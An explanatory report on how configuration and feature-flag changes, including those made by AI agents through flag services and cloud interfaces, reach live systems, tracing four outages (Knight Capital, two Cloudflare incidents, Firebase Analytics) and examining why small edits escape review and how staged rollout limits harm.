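# Configuration and feature-flag changes made by AI agents: outages, review and staged rollout

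## How a configuration change reaches a live system

Configuration is the set of values that a running program reads to determine how it behaves. Engineers keep these values separate from the code so that they can change the program's behaviour without rewriting or reinstalling it. For example, the code for a restaurant's ordering site might reject orders when the kitchen is closed, but read the opening hours from a settings page that the manager edits before a holiday.

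Large online services hold enormous numbers of configuration values and change them all the time. Facebook was already updating its configuration thousands of times a day when *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) described the company's tools for doing so. Nearly all such changes go unnoticed, but some of the largest internet outages began with one, often only a line or two long. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, now make some of these changes to live systems.

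### Flags, kill switches, defaults and thresholds

A feature flag is a named setting that turns a piece of behaviour on or off, for everyone or for chosen users. A shop can put a new checkout behind a flag and show it to staff for a week while customers keep using the old one. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) sorts flags by purpose: some hide unfinished features, some split users into groups for an experiment, some reserve features for paying customers, and some help operators run the system.

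A kill switch is a feature flag that engineers keep ready to turn off a faulty feature quickly. If a new checkout starts losing orders, turning off its flag restores the old one. Engineers can also turn off a working feature to reduce load. Hodgson's example is the panel of recommended products on a home page, which takes a lot of computing to generate and which a shop can do without when traffic is heavy.

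A default is the value a system uses when nobody has chosen another. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, reports that most users keep the default and warns that a wrong one does a lot of harm. Changing a default therefore affects everyone who never chose a value.

A threshold is a number at which a system acts, such as by blocking a payment or raising an alarm. Suppose a bank holds any foreign card payment above £500 until the customer confirms it. If someone changes the threshold and leaves out a zero, the limit becomes £50, and customers abroad have their cards refused when they pay for dinner.

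### One edit on two routes

In a hypothetical example, a shop's checkout program sends each card payment to a bank's computer and waits up to 30 seconds for an answer before giving up. Engineers call this limit a timeout. Customers have complained that the page freezes while they wait, so someone decides to cut the timeout to 3 seconds.

If the number is in the code, the engineer edits that line, and the software that tracks versions of the code produces a diff, a list of the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. Here the diff shows one line removed and one added. A colleague reads it and may ask whether the bank always answers within three seconds. Automated tests then run the changed program against prepared cases. After the tests, a build turns the source code into a package that servers can run, and customers get the new version only after that.

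The change reaches users gradually through a staged rollout, in which engineers apply it to a small share of traffic first and widen it only while measurements stay healthy. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, whose network carries and protects the traffic of many websites, releases its software. A new version first handles employees' traffic, then a growing percentage of customers' traffic, starting with customers on the free plan. If measurements go wrong at any stage, an automatic process restores the old version. A change commonly takes hours or days to go from an edited line to the last server.

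Now suppose the number is stored in configuration. The engineer opens a console, a web page that lists the service's settings, changes 30 to 3 and saves. A script can make the same change through an interface call, a message in a fixed format that one program sends to another. No build follows, because the code hasn't changed. A distribution system copies the new value to the servers, and the checkout program uses it for the next payment.

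Facebook's distribution system, as Tang and colleagues describe it, works as a tree. A central machine records the change and passes it to a layer of intermediate machines, each holding a full copy of the configuration. A small helper program on every server keeps a connection open to one of those machines, receives the new value and saves it to disk, so applications can carry on with the saved values if the whole system breaks down. A change took about four and a half seconds to travel from the central record to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents. Cloudflare's equivalent, Quicksilver, delivers a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. Rollback, which means returning a system to its earlier configuration or code, can be just as quick, because the engineer only has to re-enter the old value.

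It would be easy to conclude that the configuration route is fast because it has no checks, but the two properties are separate. Facebook put a configuration change through four safeguards:

- automatic checks of the values against set rules
- the same review by a colleague that code received
- tests in an isolated environment, for changes that affected the user-facing products
- a trial on a canary, the first small group of machines or users to receive a change

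The canary trial took about ten minutes. After that, the change took about fifteen seconds to go from being saved to reaching the last server. Skipping the canary therefore shortens the process by about ten minutes but does not make the change spread faster.

Many companies have not rolled out configuration changes gradually. Google's chapter notes that configuration is often in an untested, or even untestable, environment. InfoQ's *Configuration as a Control Plane* adds that configuration changes often move faster than software releases and may bypass some of the checks that code gets. Cloudflare had no gradual rollout for configuration before two outages in November and December 2025, each of which began with a change that went to the entire network at once. By May 2026, it had put most of its internal configuration changes on the same gradual path as its software.

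### Why companies built the fast route

The oldest reason for changing configuration separately from code is to respond to emergencies, because engineers cannot wait for a build during an outage. When a group of Facebook's servers was in trouble, one configuration change moved traffic away from it and another turned off features that used a lot of computing. In Google's chapter, the two usual occasions for configuring anything are first installation, when there is plenty of time, and an emergency.

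Security changes are similarly urgent. In December 2025 Cloudflare's staff were rushing to release protection against a newly found weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, before attackers could use it. The company also constantly updates its models for detecting automated visitors, because the people behind those visitors keep adapting. Customers can change their own settings too, and a website owner who writes a rule to block an attacker wants it to take effect immediately.

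Experiments are less urgent but need many small adjustments. To test whether a new button increases sales, a company shows it to some users and compares them with the rest. Facebook used configuration to set the share of users who saw a new feature (1%, 5% or 10%), so it could change the share without rebuilding the site.

Kill switches need the fastest delivery of all, since one that takes a day to work is of little use. Hodgson observes that operators will not be happy if they must put out a new release to flip one. They also need the switch to work everywhere at once, but a route that allows this spreads mistakes just as widely. In September 2026, Google crashed a large number of iPhone apps through such a route when it removed an obsolete flag (Mourits and Kahn, 2026, *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026*).

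All four are good reasons to have a fast route, but weaker reasons to send every change through it. Cloudflare's teams used Quicksilver for all their configuration, urgent or not. After the two outages, the company concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

Flags can also hide a feature, so engineers can deploy its code, that is, install it on the live servers, weeks before any customer sees it. Vercel, which hosts websites and sells a flag service, calls deploying code and releasing a feature "two separate decisions". Facebook's engineers commonly put new code into production switched off, then turned it on for the people who had built it, a growing share of employees, some users in one region and finally users worldwide. In 2014 they created or updated tens of thousands of flag projects.

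This separation lets teams add unfinished work to the shared code every day and lets a manager time a launch to a marketing campaign. But reviewers approve the code while it is off, and the risk arrives later, when somebody flips a flag without changing any code. A flip can have large consequences. After repeated rehearsals, Vercel once switched a live product from one database to another just by flipping a flag.

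### How an agent reaches a setting

Google's chapter loosely defines configuration as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior". Agents now use the same interfaces. An agent told to shorten a checkout timeout, for example, could do it in at least four ways.

An agent could edit a file in a repository, the shared store where a team keeps its code and often its configuration. The edit leaves a diff, and the agent normally proposes the change for a person to accept. LaunchDarkly, which sells a flag service, publishes a procedure like this for removing old flags. The agent checks whether the flag is safe to remove in every environment (each separate copy of the system, such as those for testing and for customers), finds where the code refers to it, edits the code and submits the change for review. How much protection the review gives depends on what happens after acceptance.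 At Facebook, a program watched the repository and sent accepted changes to the live servers within seconds, so a reviewer's approval was the last human step.

An agent could also change a flag by typing a command. Vercel's command-line tool lets engineers and their coding agents create and archive flags, choose which users see a feature, and run rollouts.

An agent can change much more through a cloud provider's interface, which accepts from programs the same instructions that engineers give by clicking in a console. In May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made generally available a server that lets agents call any part of its interface with a single tool (AWS, 2026). Customers can limit an agent's permissions and log its calls. The log helps people work out what happened after a change, but it does not ensure that anyone else reviews the change beforehand.

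Flag services give agents the most direct way to change a live system. Several now have a tool connection built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. With LaunchDarkly's, a user can ask in plain language for a flag to be turned on in all environments, and the agent does it. Unleash offers agents one tool that enables or disables a flag in an environment and another that creates flags, including kill switches, though its documentation labels the connection experimental and advises against using it in production. Datadog also lets agents create flags. Optimizely warns that creating or updating a flag through its connection modifies live data. According to its documentation, the agent confirms the project, environment and details before committing anything, and the user should read that confirmation carefully. This check relies on one person,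 who may already have read many such messages that day.

The same edit, from 30 to 3, can go through a reviewer, a set of tests and a canary, or need only a click on "approve". Which checks apply depends on the path and permissions the company has given the agent, not on the agent's skill. Meta wrote, in introducing a podcast with its configuration engineers, that the need for safeguards grows as AI makes developers faster.

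### Trigger, latent defect and blast radius

The shop's checkout program might contain an old fault that makes it resend a payment after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt went through. With a limit of 30 seconds, the bank almost always answered in time, so the fault caused no trouble for years. Once the limit drops to 3 seconds, a busy Saturday when the bank needs 5 is enough to expose it. The program gives up on payments that the bank is about to approve and sends them again, so customers pay twice.

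The edit is the trigger: it sets off the failure by exposing a latent defect, the older fault of resending payments unsafely. A reviewer reading the diff would have seen 30 change to 3, but nothing about payments being sent twice.

In 2025, faulty code that had already passed a region-by-region rollout caused an outage at Google's cloud business. The faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, according to the company's report, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) finds that outages at Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft similarly combined a trigger with a software defect. He argues that the fastest ways to change a system are usually outside the code pipeline, where more people use them and changes get less review.

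Older figures from Google support distinguishing an outage's trigger from its root cause. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems, which are written accounts of incidents, their causes and the planned remedies. Between 2010 and 2017, configuration changes triggered 31% of the outages and new program versions triggered 37%. Software ranks first among root causes, at about 41%, and configuration is not among the top five categories. The figures do not include how many changes of each kind Google made, so they cannot show whether a configuration change is riskier than a code change.

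The damage that Saturday depends on the blast radius, the share of users, machines or traffic that a bad change can harm before someone stops it. If the value 3 has reached 20 of the shop's 1,000 servers, about 2% of payments are at risk while the engineers find the problem, compared with all payments if it reached every server in five seconds.

People who write or judge rules for agents with access to settings need to know why such small edits get past the people and tests meant to catch them. They also need to know what oversight an agent needs when it can make the same edit as an engineer through the same interface, and how much of the harm a staged rollout can prevent, since some defects will stay hidden until something triggers them.

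## Four failures traced from a small edit to an outage

Postmortems differ in length and candour, but the same five questions can be put to nearly all of them:

1. What did a person or a program change?
2. Which latent defect did the change expose?
3. How far did the change spread, and how fast?
4. Who noticed the failure, and when?
5. What ended it?

Google's engineers answer the first two questions under separate headings. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem* reprints their invented case, in which a search service for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after a new sonnet is discovered. The latent defect was that the program had always leaked a little of the server's resources when someone searched for a word that wasn't in his known works. Such searches were rare and did no visible harm until the trigger, when many people searched at once for an unfamiliar word from the sonnet.

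Companies often don't explain publicly why a change caused a failure. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud services, including one about a Gmail failure in April 2022. Google said that a configuration change, of a kind its engineers often make to improve performance, had "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". Engineers rolled it back, and the delays ended after 65 minutes. Google did not explain why the change did harm. The published accounts of the next four failures are much fuller.

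### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, took each large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

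In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors. Its programmers wrote new code and reused an old flag to turn it on. The flag had once turned on a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed from the servers. Knight now planned to delete Power Peg, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the new code instead.

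Over several days from 27 July, Knight copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server therefore still had Power Peg and would still run it when the flag was set.

Power Peg had also been broken for seven years. When Knight still used it, a counter tracked how many shares the router had traded and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone turned it on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the parent order was complete.

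Knight had introduced the new code gradually, but this did not help because no order carried the flag until the exchange's programme opened on 1 August. That morning seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth received 212 of them and sent out millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Closing those positions cost it more than $460 million.

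Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit.

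The engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working properly, which made Power Peg respond to the flag on those servers too. The damage continued until Knight stopped sending orders. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

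The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. That is probably right, but the check would have caught only the missing copy. The broken function would have stayed on any server that had it until someone deleted it.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare scores each request to its customers' websites by how likely it is to come from a bot. A machine-learning model computes the score using the traits listed in a "feature file". Every five minutes a program rebuilds this file from a database and sends it to every machine in the network.

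*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on that database at 11:05 UTC as part of an effort to make it safer. The change let users see certain underlying tables listed, which they could already reach indirectly. The program that built the feature file requested a list of columns without specifying which part of the database to search, so it now got the same columns more than once. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200.

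That number mattered because the software that handles visitors' requests, known as the proxy, set aside memory for at most 200 features. The limit had looked generous. When a file exceeded it, the newest version of the proxy crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors saw error pages. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would have taken 60 features only to about 120, so the published figures do not quite fit together.)

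Nobody edited the file that broke the network. To foresee the failure, a reviewer of the permission change would have had to know that one program depended on the old, shorter list and that another would fail if the list became too long.

The gradual rollout also misled the people investigating the outage. Engineers were applying the new permissions to the database one part of the cluster at a time. The program produced a good or bad file depending on which part answered its query, and each file went to the entire network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's staff mistook this for an attack, partly because the company's status page, which another provider hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

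According to Cloudflare's timeline, errors began at 11:28. An automated test detected them at 11:31, and staff had opened an incident call by 11:35. They spent the next hour and a half working on a storage service, which was one of the services the outage had disrupted. A bypass at 13:05 reduced the harm, but staff weren't confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old, working one at 14:30. Some services needed restarting, and the last recovered at 17:06.

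Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, and most of its core traffic stopped flowing. The older version of the proxy showed no error pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned real people away. Customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed.

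Cloudflare put the outage at about two hours and ten minutes in its December repair plan, but the timeline shows just over three hours to the main fix and more than five and a half to full recovery. The postmortem also gives two different starting times, 11:20 and 11:28. Anyone comparing outages should check which moments each company counts as the start and end.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

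Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare's staff were hurrying to protect customers from the vulnerability in React. To inspect larger requests, they used the company's gradual rollout system to raise the amount of each request that the proxy holds in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They turned the tool off because nobody needed it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic.

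That switch-off went through the company's global configuration system, which reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explains why this caused an outage in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*. The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which ran another set of rules. Staff followed the standard procedure and disabled the rule with a kill switch meant for misbehaving rules. They had used this switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read its results, which did not exist, and returned an error to the visitor. The faulty code had been in the older version of the proxy for many years.

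The change went out at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reverted the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The failure affected websites that used both the older proxy and a set of rules managed by Cloudflare. These websites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company carried.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this as a case of people "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Staff sent the memory change through the gradual system and the switch-off through the instant one, which made sense if they judged each change by its intended effect. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* calls the switch-off "seemingly innocent", and it would have seemed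 so to most reviewers.

Undoing the change took about a minute, but the revert came 21 minutes after the alerts. Cloudflare later wrote that in both outages its own security controls had kept employees from the tools they needed. After November, the company had begun work on gradual rollout for configuration but had not finished it.

### Firebase Analytics, 28 September 2026

Google Analytics for Firebase is a software kit that developers build into their apps to measure how people use them. The kit downloads flags from Google's servers, and some of these flags serve as kill switches for faulty new features. Google's engineers remove flags they no longer need. On 28 September they deleted one such flag in a two-line change that passed the existing tests.

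They had missed a remaining reference to the flag in the kit. According to Mourits and Kahn, the kit did not check whether each flag it received had a name. It crashed when it reached the missing flag, and the app crashed with it. The deletion happened at 17:38 Pacific time, and three minutes later the faulty configuration began to reach servers around the world by the same global route as the kill switches.

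Gangwar (2026) reported in *Thousands of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)* that thousands of iPhone apps started crashing on launch, some with more than 5,000 times their usual number of crashes. For each user, the app crashed once, and the kit then went back to the configuration it had stored earlier. Google saw no phones stuck in a cycle of crashes. Without that fallback, an app could have crashed at every launch until it received a corrected file.

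Crash alerts and complaints from outside developers reached Google at 17:59. Its public status pages showed no problem throughout the outage because they mostly measure server health, and the servers were delivering the faulty configuration normally. Engineers traced the failure to the deleted flag at 19:16 and finished the rollback at 19:52, 2 hours and 11 minutes after the bad configuration first went out.

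Developers kept seeing high crash counts for many hours. Gangwar attributed this to stored data that continued to cause crashes. Mourits and Kahn instead attribute it to delayed reporting, because a phone uploads its crash report only when the user next opens the app successfully. Many reports therefore arrived long after the crashes they described. Anyone judging the rollback by that evening's crash count might have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

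### The four side by side

| | Knight Capital, 1 Aug 2012 | Cloudflare, 18 Nov 2025 | Cloudflare, 5 Dec 2025 | Firebase Analytics, 28 Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | An old flag got a new meaning; one of eight servers kept the old code | Database permissions | A kill switch turned off an internal testing tool | Two lines deleted to remove an obsolete flag |
| **Latent defect** | An unused function had lost the counter that stopped it (since 2005) | A query returned too many rows; the proxy crashed above 200 features | The proxy read results that did not exist (for many years) | The kit did not check that a flag had a name |
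| **Spread** | One server, then the others after a mistaken rollback | Whole network, with a new file every five minutes | Whole network in about a minute | Global, starting within three minutes |
| **First warning** | E-mails from 8:01, which nobody acted on | Automated test, three minutes after the first errors | Automated alerts, three minutes after the change | Crash alerts and developers' reports, after 18 minutes |
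| **What ended it** | Knight stopped sending orders | Staff restored an old file and restarted the proxy | Staff reverted the change | Staff restored the earlier configuration |
| **Harm** | Over $460 million lost in about 45 minutes | Most core traffic disrupted for about three hours | 28% of web traffic for 25 minutes | Thousands of apps crashed over 2 h 11 min |

Detection was fairly quick in the three recent cases, and most of the time went on the work that followed. In November, Cloudflare needed about two hours to get from the first alert to the right file. Google needed 77 minutes to connect the crashes with a flag that its engineers had deleted shortly before. A fast rollback is of little use until engineers know what to roll back, and Knight's engineers did further harm by guessing.

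None of the four accounts attributes the edit to an AI agent. The SEC refers to "one of Knight's technicians". Cloudflare and Google write "we", which leaves open what tools their engineers used. The program that produced the bad feature file in November 2025 was running an ordinary database query on a timer, although the file was meant for a machine-learning model. The four cases therefore show what small edits can do, but not how often agents make bad ones. They are still relevant to agents because what followed each edit did not depend on who made it. For example, a missing name would have crashed the same phones whether an engineer or an agent had deleted the flag.

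### How often configuration triggers an outage

Four famous failures cannot show how common the pattern is, and the available counts measure different things.

The biggest is still Google's, in which configuration changes triggered 31% of outages and new program versions 37%, about two thirds in total. Every other trigger was much less common, including changes in users' behaviour (9%) and hardware (2%).

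Facebook's share was lower. Over only three months, 16% of its high-impact incidents were related to configuration management, according to besthub.dev's summary of the company's 2015 paper. Facebook already reviewed and tested its configuration with unusual care, so this may be close to what a company can expect with good checks in place. The lower share may also reflect a different way of counting.

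*An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) cites a finding that misconfigurations were the second largest cause of disruption at one of Google's main services. In that study, a misconfiguration is an erroneous value. Google's 31% figure is broader because it includes any outage that followed a configuration change, even if the new value was reasonable and merely exposed an old bug.

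The newest figures come from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of operators from February and March of that year. Among 122 respondents who had suffered a major network outage in the past three years, 41% named configuration or change management failure as one of the most common causes. Respondents named it more often than any other cause, though the share was nine percentage points lower than a year earlier.

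Configuration was the leading cause of outages of computer systems and software in previous years but has dropped to second place. Respondents could choose up to three causes, and 53% chose faults in software and firmware (the software built into devices), while 51% chose configuration. This difference should not carry much weight, because only 74 people answered the question and two percentage points amount to about one person. The percentages are shares of respondents, so an operator with ten configuration failures counts the same as an operator with one.

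Claims that configuration is the leading trigger of outages often rest on combined categories. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report for the statement that "configuration and deployment changes" are the largest category across cloud providers. Its examples are Meta's six-hour outage of October 2021, which began with a configuration change to the company's backbone network, and the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. A category this wide supports the view that change is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether changes to settings trigger more outages than changes to software.

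Configuration failures are sometimes hard to distinguish from code failures. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on simulated failures, classifies a software patch as a configuration fault if its only defect is a wrong setting, even though the patch arrives as source code. Google classifies changes by how they were delivered, so it would probably count the same patch as a program release. Knight's disaster is just as hard to classify, because the technician made a mistake installing code, but a reused flag determined when the old code ran.

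A reader commenting on Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) points out that if engineers release faulty code behind a feature flag, the failure will appear when someone turns the flag on and will look like a configuration failure. A company that puts more features behind flags could therefore attribute a larger share of its failures to configuration, even if its engineers were no more careless than before.

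According to the post, configuration changes may turn up in more incidents only because companies make more of them. Facebook's engineers did change configuration more often than code, according to *Configuration Testing* (2019). Suppose a company makes 9,000 configuration changes and 1,000 code changes in a month, and each kind causes five outages. Configuration changes then cause half the outages, but a single code change is nine times as likely to cause one.

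The post's author does not believe the illusion explains everything, but this is a judgement and he has no rates to support it. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, concludes that configuration changes are "just as risky as code changes" but often get less testing and a less careful release. It bases this on individual incidents, such as a global outage at an organisation that could send out configuration in seconds while code took hours or days. Such incidents are decent evidence that a configuration change can do as much harm as a code change, but not that it is equally likely to do harm.

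Configuration changes probably cause a larger share of the worst outages than of ordinary ones. *Reading postmortems*, which draws on a search for published accounts of global outages, reports that configuration bugs were the most common cause of the really bad ones its author had seen. The sample is selective, because companies mainly publish accounts of failures that the public noticed. But the finding is plausible, because a configuration change that reaches every server at once is more likely to cause a global outage than a program release that stops at the first few.

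*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) reports that engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, made a disproportionate share of their post-incident changes in repositories that hold a lot of configuration. But the fix may not be in the same place as the trigger. For example, an engineer can respond to a software bug by lowering a limit in the configuration.

Configuration triggers a substantial share of serious outages, between a sixth and a third at the two companies that counted incidents directly. None of the published figures cited here gives the risk of a single change, so they don't support a rule that treats every edit to a setting as more dangerous than an edit to code.

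### The objection that the fault was in the code

All four failures needed faulty code, so a programmer could fairly object that the bugs were to blame rather than the configuration. A sound router would have stopped when it had filled an order, and a sound proxy would have rejected a file that was too long. On this view, a company should spend its effort on better programs, not on settings.

Cloudflare has supplied the best evidence for the objection. In its account of the finished repairs, it traces both of its outages to code written on the assumption that input would always be valid. AI reviewers now check new code against Cloudflare's mandatory programming rules, and the company believes that under those rules the two outages would have been "rejected merge requests", meaning proposed additions to the shared code that were turned down. Google's figures also support the objection, because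 they show software as the most common root cause.

But the rules came after the outages. One of them bans the Rust command that crashed the proxy in November, which engineers had little reason to single out beforehand. Better programming languages do not prevent every outage either. Cloudflare notes that a stricter language would have prevented December's bug, and its newer proxy, written in Rust, did avoid it, but the Rust proxy was the one that crashed in November. Knight's defect went unnoticed for seven years, and December's for many years. Better code has fewer such defects, but a company still has to plan for the ones it has not found.

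A configuration change can also cause a failure when the program has no bug. At the bank whose threshold lost a zero, the program holds every payment above £50, as designed. *Configuration Testing* describes both valid changes that expose dormant bugs and values that are not plainly wrong but cause unwanted behavior. A code review would help with the dormant bugs but not with the bank's failure, because the bank's code needs no correction.

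The objection also leaves out the size of the outages. If Cloudflare had first turned off the testing tool on 1% of its servers, December's bug would still have occurred, but far fewer visitors would have seen an error. Cloudflare's repair plan, written two weeks after that outage, described the ability to change configuration everywhere within seconds as "the core commonality" of its two failures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* likewise attributes November's outage to the spread of a configuration file. This is compatible with what Cloudflare later wrote about its code, because correct code would have prevented the errors and a gradual release would have limited how many visitors saw them.

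Knight's failure would have been harder to contain through gradual release alone. Only 212 customer orders went through the broken function at first, yet the loss averaged over $2 million per order. Exposing a small share of traffic limits the damage only if the harm from each piece of traffic is also limited. Knight also needed a cap on the router's spending and a mechanism to shut the router off when it reached that cap.

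According to the SEC, Knight ran a weekend disaster drill with test data in October 2011, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote real prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, but it repaired only the defect that had caused the loss. It changed the system concerned and added a line to a checklist without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders to the market, and the router failed ten months later.

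## Why small configuration changes escape review

A harmful configuration change can get past review because nobody looks at it or because the reviewer has no way to see the danger. Requiring a second person to approve every change helps when nobody would otherwise look. It does little for a reviewer who sees a value change from 30 to 3 but doesn't know that the checkout program resends payments.

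### Changes that nobody reviews

Console edits are the most obvious gap in review, because a console may apply a new value as soon as somebody clicks "save". A console can instead require review first. Meta's developers adjust experiments in its mobile apps through a web page, and *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou et al., 2024) describes a system that starts testing a change on users only after a colleague has reviewed and accepted it.

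Small configuration changes tend to escape review when a team builds its own way of changing settings. Maurer writes in *Fail at Scale*, an account of outages at Facebook, that teams there were "sometimes tempted to handle configurations in a one-off way". Facebook made everyone use one system so that the same procedures covered every kind of configuration.

Programs also write a large share of configuration. At Facebook, automation submitted 39% of all configuration changes, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, part of a series summarising the company's 2015 paper. Automation submitted about 89% of changes to "raw" files, which Facebook did not generate from source code.

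Cloudflare's bot-detection file, which brought down its network in November 2025, was regenerated every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for anyone to read each version. People can review the program that writes such a file, and the program that receives it can check each new copy. Cloudflare has since promised to treat the files it generates as cautiously as input from users. According to paddo, this caution is needed because these files have no versions or size limit and "arrive faster than anything you review".

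Amazon's cloud outage of 19 October 2025 also began with automation. According to paddo, two copies of a program were updating Amazon's DNS records, which tell computers where on the network to find a service. One copy stalled, then resumed and applied an old plan. The other, which had already applied a newer plan, then ran a clean-up that deleted the record now in use. No person had proposed the deletion, so no reviewer had a chance to reject it. A major database service was down for nearly three hours, and other services were affected for about fourteen.

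Sometimes engineers change a system without thinking of it as configuration, as when Cloudflare's staff changed database permissions and so lengthened the bot-detection file. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (2011) found that between 21.7% and 57.3% of misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under examination, some of them on different computers. A rule that covers only a team's own settings would miss these. Outside suppliers make the problem worse. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, studied technology changes at financial firms and found that most firms could not see all the changes their suppliers made, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

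Companies often shorten or skip approval in an emergency. In the FCA's data, emergency changes led to incidents about as often as changes overall (1.5% compared with 1.6%). The regulator wasn't sure why, but suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open. In that case, staff might record any new harm as part of the existing incident, which would make emergency changes look safer than they are.

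DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a long-running research programme on software delivery, recommends making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies so that nobody needs an exemption. A company also has to decide who may overrule a check. At Facebook, an engineer ignored a failed canary trial and released the change, which exposed a race condition (a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order) and crashed the program.

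Most figures on how often changes go unreviewed concern code. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, collected 939,011 accepted changes from 182 open-source projects and found that only 43% had a reviewer. Open-source projects have their own customs, so the share of changes with a reviewer could be quite different at a company.

Review appears to be declining. paddo cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which changes merged with no review rose by 31.3%. He concludes that a third more changes now reach production unread. But the increase alone doesn't show what share of changes went unreviewed to begin with, and a rise from 10% to 13% would matter much less than a rise from 50% to 66%. He also points out that the data do not connect individual changes with later failures. Merge counts also leave out console edits, which never pass through a repository.

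### What the diff leaves out

A reviewer of a configuration change needs at least three facts that the diff does not contain: how the code uses the value, what state the system is in, and how many machines will read the value. Suppose a small hotel chain and a large online shop make identical diffs that raise the number of database connections per server from 10 to 12. Each company's database accepts at most 500 connections at once, and other programs already hold 60 of them.

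| | Hotel chain | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Servers that read the value** | 5 | 40 |
| **What the code does with it** | Opens connections as needed, up to this number | Opens this many at startup and won't start without them |
| **Connections before the change, with the other 60** | At most 110 | 460 |
| **Connections needed after it** | At most 120 | 540 |

Nothing happens at the hotel chain, but at the shop the database has room for only 36 of the 40 servers, and the other four cannot restart. A careful reviewer who knew about the 40 servers would multiply 40 by 12 and approve the change, since 480 is below the limit. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would also have to know that other programs hold 60 connections. If the shop's code opened connections only when it needed them, the new value might never cause trouble.

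*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2020) describes a change to Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data on many computers. Somebody changed one security setting from "false" to "true". Both values were valid, but "true" made Hadoop run code that contained an unknown bug. The failure appeared only later, when somebody tried to refresh the queue of incoming requests. A reviewer reading the diff could have prevented it only by discovering a bug that Hadoop's own programmers had missed.

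Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic for other companies, failed for eight and a half hours on 29 October 2025 after a customer entered settings that Microsoft called "valid and non-malicious". According to paddo, two versions of the control system processed the settings, and the resulting configuration triggered a dormant bug. Because the settings were valid, a reviewer would have had no error in them to correct.

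A value can also be wrong only because it conflicts with another value. The 2011 study of configuration errors found that such conflicts accounted for 12.2% to 29.7% of mistakes in individual settings. A diff shows the changed value and perhaps a few lines around it, but the conflicting value may be in another file.

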